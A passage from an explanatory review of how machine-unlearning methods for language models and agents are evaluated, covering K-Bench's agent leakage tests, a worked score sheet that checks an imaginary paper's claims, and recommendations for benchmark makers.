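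Another experiment changed both the weights and the memory of a medical question-answering system. Afterwards, searches of the memory returned none of the deleted items, but the system still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly, the same as before. The unlearning may have failed, or the model may know enough medicine to answer without those items. Only a comparison with a reference system built without them could show which.

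Deleted information may also return later if someone rebuilds a search index or restores a backup. Few benchmarks check for this. MUSE, for example, measures whether a model stays useful over successive unlearning requests, but not whether material from earlier requests returns.

### K-Bench: testing an agent

*K-Bench*, from September 2026, introduces a benchmark for unlearning in agents, systems that let a model reason in writing and call tools before it answers. The researchers invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 of them to forget. In each experiment, they put the details in one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of searchable text or a structured database.

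They then read six outputs: the agent's written reasoning, what it sent to its tools, what the tools sent back, its search results, its final answer, and a summary they requested afterwards. A question counted as a leak if the right detail appeared in any of them. The researchers fixed the statistical tests in advance. They gave no verdict when the untreated agent leaked on fewer than 10% of questions or hardly ever gave the details in its answers, since there would be too little to forget.

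The main score multiplies three numbers:

$$(1 - L)\,(1 - |\Delta_{\text{retain}}|)\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $L$ is the leakage about the people to forget, $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$ is the change in what the agent reveals about everyone else, and $\Delta_{\text{fail}}$ is the increase in runs that the agent doesn't complete properly. The last factor matters a great deal. ECO, the method that corrupts the representation of forget questions, stopped every full leak from the database on a Llama model. But the agent failed in 73% of runs, up from 9%, so the score was only 0.345.

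When the details were in the prompt, the text collection or the database, tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected no leaks, while the Llama agent leaked on 22% to 86% of questions. The paper describes the older benchmarks as blind to these leaks. Their result was correct for the weights, which never contained the details, but it doesn't show that the whole system is free of leaks.

How much a filter called StaR helps depends on what the adversary can see. With the details in the database, it reduced leaks in the Llama agent's final answers from 83% of questions to 46%, but the details still appeared in what the database returned, so the total leak rate stayed at about 86%. A customer who sees only the answers would learn less, but an employee who reads the logs would learn as much as before. None of the methods in this comparison deletes the record from the database, although deleting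 it would be the obvious first step for a real request.

The researchers also tested 20 published methods on details stored in the weights of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. None demonstrably removed the details. On Llama, 16 of the 20 left an agent that failed in at least half of its runs, compared with 11 on Mistral and five on Qwen. The Llama figure somewhat overstates the damage, because the untreated Llama agent already failed in 50.5% of runs. Many of the methods also train the model on plain questions and answers, which can make it lose the format that agents need. Training in that format might help, but the researchers didn't try it. The results are therefore good evidence that these methods don't transfer to agents in their current form, but weaker evidence that they couldn't be adapted to do so.

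A paper that tests only one model has little basis for saying that its method is the best in general. In one comparison, FLAT came first on Llama, RMU on Mistral and LoKU on Qwen. In a separate comparison of six methods, the choice of method explained 64% of the variation in scores, and the particular combination of method and model explained another 24%.

A high score on K-Bench isn't evidence that data was deleted. ECO leaves the 1,000 people's details in the weights, yet on Mistral it scored 0.911, higher than the 0.871 of a model retrained without those people. The researchers also told ECO which questions to block, so its score is an upper limit for a version that has to detect them. The benchmark checks only for the details of the person in the question, but with ECO, the agent often looked up someone else and gave that person's details instead. When the researchers counted the cases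 where that other person was also on the forget list, ECO's leakage score in the text and database experiments roughly doubled, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

### One score sheet, five claims

Suppose the imaginary paper from the start of this section tests its method on a model with 8 billion parameters and reports the following scores.

| Test | Original model | After unlearning | Retrained reference |
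|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors: overlap with the right answers | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| TOFU, 20 authors: forget quality | – | 0.00025 | 1 |
| MUSE News: verbatim continuation (VerbMem) | 58 | 6 | 21 |
| MUSE News: privacy leakage (PrivLeak) | −96% | +38% | 0% |
| WMDP biology: accuracy | 64% | 27% | None |
| MMLU: accuracy | 62% | 61% | None |

The three scores that measure unwanted knowledge dropped sharply, and general knowledge hardly changed, but these results support a much weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

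| Claim | Verdict | Main tests missing |
|---|---|---|
| The influence of the data is gone | Contradicted | None needed to reject it |
| Nobody can get the authors' details | Unsupported beyond direct questions in English | Rewording, other languages, attacks using the weights, the number of people exposed |
| Nobody can tell which articles were in the data | Contradicted | None needed to reject it |
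| The model no longer reproduces the articles | Unsupported beyond one kind of prompt | Results for each passage, repeated sampling, near-copies, articles it may still quote |
| The model has lost hazardous knowledge | Unsupported beyond multiple choice | Written answers, realistic tasks, virology, further training if the weights are public |

The deletion claim fails on forget quality, which is 0.00025. With 400 questions, that corresponds to a gap of 0.15 between the unlearned and retrained models, and the test can detect gaps above about 0.10. The overlap of 0.04 is also far from the retrained model's 0.38, although it would be a good score for output suppression.

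The privacy leakage score is also inconsistent with the deletion claim. At +38%, it is far outside MUSE's range of −5% to +5%, so someone who can read the model's probabilities could often tell the articles targeted for unlearning from new ones. The score is not direct evidence about the invented authors, because the articles come from a different dataset.

An average copying score of 6 out of 100 could mean that the model gets a few words right in every passage, or that it recites six passages in 100 perfectly and gets nothing right in the rest, a difference that would matter a lot to a publisher.

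The model's WMDP score of 27% is close to what guessing would give. But the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without most of the relevant biology scored about 40%, which suggests that part of the drop comes from unlearning disrupting the model's answers.

The authors could still write an accurate abstract: "On one 8-billion-parameter model, our method stops most direct answers about invented authors, reduces verbatim continuation of news articles and lowers accuracy on biology multiple-choice questions to near chance. It also lowers the MMLU score by one point. It does not match a retrained model." If a company then connected this model to a search tool, none of these scores would measure what the combined system reveals.

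### Rules for benchmark makers

Benchmark makers could prevent many of these misreadings by stating which claims each score can support. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) moves toward this by pairing common failures with the evidence needed to find them. For example, if a model passes the standard questions but fails reworded ones, the survey classes the result as fragile suppression. If scores conflict with what people see in the outputs, it recommends checking the metric itself, using other metrics and having people or language models do an audit.

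A paper should also label each metric with its goal, because the metric's best value can depend on that goal, as with the overlap of 0.04 in the score sheet.

A paper should also keep its test questions separate from the training and tuning of the method it tests. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make models forget people from RWKU, is a good example. It keeps one group of prompts out of training, the decision when to stop and the RWKU scores. A different model judges the answers to these prompts than the one that supplies the training reward. The paper also labels measures such as the reward and answer length as diagnostics of the training, not evidence of forgetting.

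A public set of held-out questions won't stay unseen for long. Benchmarks with invented people can avoid this problem because their makers can generate more people. K-Bench includes a fixed set of people, which makes scores comparable, and the program that created them. Anyone who suspects that a method fits the fixed set too closely can use the program to generate a new set and test the method on that.

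Benchmark makers should also release their reference models, preferably several trained with different random seeds, so that researchers don't skip the comparison to save computation. If a benchmark has no retrained reference, its makers can release the original model and its outputs. K-Bench provides transcripts from the untreated agents and requires transcripts with each method submitted to its public ranking, so that others can recompute the score.

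Papers also need to check their code. K-Bench found that OpenUnlearning's version of UNDIAL computes a quite different objective from the one in the UNDIAL paper, partly because it includes text that training should ignore. Anyone who used that version may have tested a different method from the published one. K-Bench also failed to reproduce SimNPO's published forgetting results on TOFU from the documented recipe, and the release doesn't record the settings that produced them.

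Finally, the retain set should resemble the data a developer would have. Ren and colleagues point out that TOFU's retained questions closely resemble its forget questions, which tends to reduce the damage from unlearning. A developer may not know what people will ask to remove, and so can't prepare a retain set that matches so closely. A benchmark could include both a closely matched retain set and a more distant one, and report results for each.

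### What the demands cost

Meeting all these demands could be expensive. To show that a leak occurs in at most about 1% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no leaks for each combination of path, access and time. The 24 combinations in the earlier example would take about 7,200 attempts, before any test of usefulness. Large companies can afford that, and they also have the training data, the weights and the logs. Enforcing these demands strictly could therefore leave most research on unlearning to the companies with the strongest interest in a good result.

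How much testing a paper needs depends mostly on how much it claims. Few papers need to cover every goal, so a paper can leave out tests that don't bear on its claim. For example, a paper on hazardous knowledge can skip the retrained reference, while WMDP is unnecessary for one on data deletion. Reviewers who ask for both add work without strengthening either claim. Exploratory work can skip most of the tests, provided the authors present it as exploratory.

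A small laboratory can still make a useful claim about data deletion. It could fine-tune a model with 1 billion parameters on invented facts, train three reference models without some of those facts, and measure whether the unlearned model is about as close to the references as they are to one another. If so, it could write: "For facts learned in fine-tuning, at this size and on these prompts, our method's output is about as close to a retrained model's as a second retrained model's would be." Few papers on language models can support such a claim. The claim wouldn't cover pretraining data or larger models, which another group could test next.

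A laboratory with even less money can test other people's claims. One well-controlled failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works for every language, prompt and model, while confirming it would take an enormous number of experiments. Such work can be very cheap, as was the keyword filter that Thaker and colleagues built for TOFU.
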